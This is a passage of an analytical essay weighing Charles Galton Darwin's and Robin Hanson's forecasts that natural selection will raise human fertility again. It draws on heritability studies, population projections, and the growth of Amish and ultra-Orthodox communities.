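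Charles Galton Darwin doubted that people could breed themselves into something better, as farmers do with cattle. "Man is, and always will be, a wild animal", he wrote (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Sir Charles Galton Darwin*). According to *The Chief Sea Lion among other Wild Animals* (Blaney, 2012), he thought a superior group might in principle decide who should marry and how many children they should have, but nobody could say who belonged in that group. Darwin was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and Blaney finds that he accepted many of its traditional beliefs with little scientific scrutiny. His argument about contraception doesn't rely on those beliefs, but it does require the instinct to have children to be heritable, and Blaney points out that he offered no evidence for this.

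The book also contains an apparent contradiction. In a line quoted in Goodreads' *The Next Million Years Quotes*, Darwin calls it "almost certain that homo sapiens will have changed into homo paediphilis", meaning a human who loves children, long before the million years are over.

Darwin (1953), replying to a critic in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, argued that natural selection will make the wish for children more common, painlessly and with hardly anyone noticing. Selection gave the higher animals strong sexual and parental instincts, which together produced enough offspring. Contraception lets people satisfy the sexual instinct without having children, and one or two children satisfy many people's parental instinct. But some people also feel a "direct instinctive wish for children", and those who feel it most will presumably have the most children.

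Darwin said this forecast applied "only thousands of years ahead". In a later essay, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), he wrote that the change might take hundreds of generations. Two hundred generations of 25 years make 5,000 years, so his two estimates are consistent with each other and with the book.

His two claims fit together because many people already want children. That wish can become more common without a new species emerging, just as tallness can. The change would also cancel the effect of contraception on population size, so people would again press against their food supply. Everything else in human nature could stay the same.

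Darwin's wish differs slightly from the motive Hanson predicts. Darwin thought people would feel "It is time for me to have another child", which is a desire for a baby. Hanson's creatures would put off having a baby if the delay led to more descendants in the end.

Darwin also thought selection would strengthen the wish for children only as far as the survival of the race required, although he added that nature tends to overshoot. That limit is doubtful, because selection depends on how many children people leave relative to others. The wish would keep spreading after the population had begun to replace itself, as long as people who felt it more strongly left more children. Darwin himself feared this outcome, because he thought a wish for children as strong as sexual desire would destroy all prospect of general prosperity.

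He said his argument would fail if contraception didn't make families smaller. That was a real possibility in 1953, when American births were rising fastest among couples who used contraception. The United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and fertility later fell below replacement, about 2.1 children per woman, in one rich country after another. *Replacement Fertility* (2024) reports that Japan's fertility fell below that level in 1974 and its population began to shrink in 2012. The populations of Italy, Russia, South Korea and China peaked between 2014 and 2022.

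### Three ways back to larger families

Bostrom describes the same situation more generally when he says that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. People's wants suit conditions that no longer exist, so some heritable differences in what people want now affect how many children they have. Selection will act on those differences until they disappear or stop affecting family size. Bostrom suggests this could raise fertility again if people came to desire offspring directly, if they developed an aversion to contraception, or if cultures that favour large families spread.

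Darwin's reply to his critic also covered the other two ways. He expected a contraceptive pill to be a "tremendous reinforcement" for any religion that considered it immoral, because its followers would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' religion.

Only a direct desire for offspring resembles what Hanson predicts. An aversion to contraception raises births only through the sexual drive, so it would stop working if people lost interest in sex. People can also learn from their culture to have large families for reasons unrelated to wanting descendants, such as obedience to God. All three would raise the birth rate, and one family could have all of them, so even a clear recovery in fertility wouldn't show that Hanson was right about motives.

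### How strongly family size runs in families

Twin studies estimate heritability, the genetic share of the differences between people, by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their DNA in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the variants that differ between people. A rough formula is

*h*² = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins).

Suppose the correlation in number of children is 0.35 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins. Heritability would then be 0.30. Shared upbringing would account for another 0.05 of the variation, and everything else, including luck, for the remaining 0.65.

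*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews estimates of the heritability of fertility. Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910 lived through the country's shift from large families to small ones. Among the women, heritability was close to zero before the shift and rose to 0.4 or 0.5 during it. It remained substantial for twins born between 1953 and 1964. A separate analysis of Danish twins from the 1950s found a heritability of slightly more than a quarter. A study in the United States found a median heritability of 0.33 for fertility, and between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about having children.

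Evolutionary theory predicts the low figure before the shift, because natural selection removes genes that reduce fertility and so leaves little heritable variation in it. When conditions change, people with different genes respond differently, and genetic variation that once had no effect on family size begins to affect it.

Studies of unrelated people give lower figures than twin studies. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in number of children among women in Britain and the Netherlands. Their method should give a lower figure because it misses rare variants, but twin studies can also overstate heritability, for example if identical twins copy each other's decisions about having children.

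Parents and children also resemble each other in how many children they have. In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A mother passes on half her genes, so doubling 0.21 gives Fisher's heritability estimate of about 0.4. A grandmother passes on a quarter, so her influence should be about half as large as the mother's, as Fisher found. If daughters had simply copied their mothers' family size, the grandmother's figure would have been about 0.21², or 0.04. But a religion that lasted for generations could also explain Fisher's numbers, because it would influence grandmother, mother and daughter alike.

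In a Danish sample of people born in 1968 and 1969, 8.8 percent had at least four siblings, and they accounted for 15.1 percent of the group's births by the end of 1994, about 1.7 times their share of the group. But nobody in the group was older than 26 by then, so the figure partly reflects people from large families having children earlier.

None of this shows that parents pass on a wish for children. Collins and Page list several traits that could make fertility heritable, including conscientiousness, the ability to attract a partner and physical fertility, and take no position on which matters most. Researchers have estimated that close to half of pregnancies in the United States are unintended, so a tendency to forget contraceptive pills would also spread if it were heritable. Better contraception would weaken that tendency's effect and strengthen the link between wanting children and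 having them.

The survey answers about desires and ideals come closest to the evidence needed to support Hanson's prediction. They suggest that genes influence how many children people want. But someone who wants exactly three children isn't trying to have as many descendants as possible.

### What heritable fertility does to a forecast

Collins and Page asked what would happen to the world's population if fertility were heritable. The United Nations assumes that, once a country has moved to small families, its fertility fluctuates around a long-term average. They replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation, the same formula that describes the Siberian foxes. The change in fertility over a generation is

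*h*² × (*θ* − *f*),

where *f* is the average number of children per woman and *θ* is the average size of the family that a child grows up in.

*θ* is larger than *f* because larger families contribute more children to the average. If three women have no children, two children and four children, they average two each. But two of the six children come from a family with two children and four come from a family with four, so the average child's family has 3.3 children, and the childless woman doesn't affect that figure.

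Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce, so *θ* is always *f* + 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation. Their generations last 30 years, so that is one child per century.

| Projection for 2095–2100 | Without heritable fertility | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
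| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

They estimated a less than 5 percent chance that the world's population would stop growing this century, compared with about 30 percent under the earlier method. They also warned that cultural or environmental changes could make fertility rise faster or more slowly. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* describes the projection as highly plausible but the paper as "permeated with strong assumptions".

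The equation can't hold for long. It would add ten children per woman in a thousand years and ten thousand in a million. Heritable variation or food would run out long before then. The projection is therefore evidence about the direction of selection over a century, but it is little evidence about where the process ends.

An earlier forecast of this kind has done badly so far. Jason Collins and Oliver Richards proposed in a working paper that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad increase to above replacement (the abstract is reproduced in First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up*). In the United States, fertility instead fell from about 2.0 children per woman in 2009 to about 1.6 in 2023. By the breeder's equation, selection would have added only about 0.14 children per woman over those fourteen years, so it could have been working as Collins expected while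 other changes pushed fertility down much faster.

### Why selection might not reverse the decline

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give two reasons to doubt that fertility must recover. Families with more children than average may still have fewer than two, and children from large families may not have large families themselves.

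They used surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which have nearly 45 percent of the world's people and 60 percent of its births. They compared how many children each cohort of women born between 1950 and 1989 had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The number fell in every group, including those with the largest families.

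Religious Americans show both problems. They have more children than other Americans, but completed fertility fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019.

The mathematics of keeping children in a group is simple. Let *F* be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has, and let *p* be the share of them who grow up to live as she did. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

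*p* × *F* < 1.

The following table assumes that half of all children are girls and that all of them survive.

| Children per woman | Share of children the group has to keep |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 91% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 33% |

To grow faster than its neighbours, a group with slightly larger families has to keep almost all its children as members, whereas one with very large families can lose most of them.

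The population can shrink even if people join high-fertility groups from outside. In one of the paper's examples, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80 percent of whom stay in the high-fertility group, while low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join it. At these rates, the population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women and still shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation. A survey of this population would find a strong correlation between parents' and children's fertility, but that correlation wouldn't show whether the population was growing.

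Children also learn from people who aren't their parents. A childless teacher can influence a thousand pupils, so a preference for small families can spread even though those who hold it have few children. Collins and Page discuss a model in which people inherit their preferences but copy their way of life from others. A new low-fertility way of life spreads quickly at first. Later, people who prefer large families despite the attractions of that way of life become more common, and fertility recovers. Fertility stays low in the model only if people keep inventing ways of life that discourage having children.

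In their 2025 book *After the Spike*, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, who worked on the study with Arenberg, also doubt that selection will reverse the decline. Their case is strong for the next century or two but weaker over a million years, because the decline would have to reach every group and none could ever recover. A single group that had large families and kept enough of its children in the group would eventually outnumber everyone else.

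But the population might die out before selection could rescue it. If every couple had 1.5 children, eight billion people would die out in about 80 generations, or 2,000 years, before Darwin's hundreds of generations had passed. In practice, family sizes vary, so the last groups to disappear would be those with the most children.

### Groups that still have large families

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that restricts its use of modern technology, numbered about 5,000 in 1900 and about 400,000 in the early 2020s. They have doubled roughly every twenty years, although few outsiders join. Amish women have about six children on average, and around 85 percent of those children join the church as adults. Each woman therefore has about 2.5 daughters who join, so the population grows about 2.5-fold per generation, which is close to the rate needed to double every twenty years.

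Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel have grown at a similar rate. They number about 1.4 million, or around 14 percent of Israel's population, and increase by about 4 percent a year. Most estimates of the share who leave the community are between 10 and 15 percent. Ultra-Orthodox women average about 6.5 children, about one fewer than twenty years earlier, so even this group fits the general decline that Arenberg and colleagues describe. Their fertility would have to fall much further before the group stopped growing.

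These groups show that a community can keep its fertility above its neighbours' despite contraception and nearby wealth, but that doesn't mean their present growth can continue. If the Amish went on doubling every twenty years, they would number eight billion in just under 300 years. They would run short of farmland long before then, and more of them would have to earn a living among outsiders, which could make it harder to keep their children in the church. Ultra-Orthodox families in Israel rely partly on public support, which taxpayers might not be able to provide for a much larger share of the population.

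If temperament affects who leaves, the groups may also be selecting for something other than a wish for children. Suppose restless or sceptical young people leave more often and later have small families. Over time, more of the people in the group would be comfortable with rules. They would have many children because the rules favour large families, and their fertility could fall if the rules changed.

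### Cultural drift

These groups are central to Hanson's recent writing. He argues that when there were many small cultures, war, famine and disease destroyed those with harmful habits, so habits that helped cultures survive persisted. Modern peace and wealth have weakened that pressure, and much of the world now loosely shares one culture, so there is less variety to select from. Norms are also changing faster than ever. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in norms that selection is too weak to correct. Low fertility is his main example.

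He expects small, insular groups with high fertility, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox, to replace the dominant culture eventually, much as Christians came to dominate the Roman Empire. He is less sure how soon selection will raise fertility again. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he contrasts the findings of Collins and Page with studies suggesting that fertility may keep falling far below replacement. One of the two replied there that it was fair to ask whether fertility would return to replacement, and that the interaction with culture needed more research.

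In *Future Fertility*, an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson put more weight on people's inclinations. He expected that in the long run a substantial share of people would have a heritable inclination to double their numbers at least every century. That requires only about 2.4 surviving children per woman, far fewer than the Amish have. He thought the economy would eventually grow more slowly than this population, so he expected incomes to fall until people could no longer afford more children.

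Cultural drift makes Hanson's prediction about motives less likely to come true soon. If insular groups take over in the next few centuries, most people will have large families because their community expects it. Hanson can still answer that customs will fail when conditions change again. A rule against the pill doesn't protect against entertainment that leaves people uninterested in marriage, but someone who wanted descendants would notice the danger and avoid it. If people kept inventing new attractions that reduced fertility, selection might gradually favour an explicit desire for descendants, which could cope with all of them. This is the most plausible way for present trends to lead to what Hanson predicts, but nobody has yet observed it.

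### What is spreading

Sperm donation is one way to distinguish a wish for descendants from piety, custom or a liking for children, because these motives lead to different choices about it. A healthy man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate, and might pay for the opportunity. In many countries, clinics compensate donors instead, and some still have trouble finding enough. Neither the Amish nor the ultra-Orthodox community encourages its men to have hundreds of children this way, although it would multiply their descendants far faster than marriage does.

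A few people behave roughly as Hanson's prediction would require. In 2023, a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor to stop donating. It believed he had fathered at least 550 children through his donations, though he may have wanted mainly to help childless couples. A heritable desire for descendants could spread very quickly if it led men to donate this much, but clinics and courts limit how many children one donor can have. Hanson would expect selection to favour people who got around such limits.

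Among ordinary parents, selection does little to favour an abstract goal of having distant descendants over a simple love of babies. Collins and Page report that in modern populations, the number of grandchildren people have rises nearly linearly with the number of children they have. Where that holds, someone who simply loves babies will leave about as many grandchildren as someone who plans for the distant future, if they have the same number of children. Selection would begin to favour one over the other only if having more children stopped leading to more grandchildren, for instance because large families could no longer raise their children well.

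The evidence supports Darwin's forecast better than Hanson's. Family size is partly heritable, and the number of children people want seems to be too. Some groups with large families are growing very fast. But the clearest growth is in religious communities, and no study has shown that people are becoming more likely to value descendants as a final goal.

A love of babies would also do little to make uploads copy themselves, since the copies would be adults. Even if Darwin were right about every biological human, that would be weak evidence about what their digital descendants would want.
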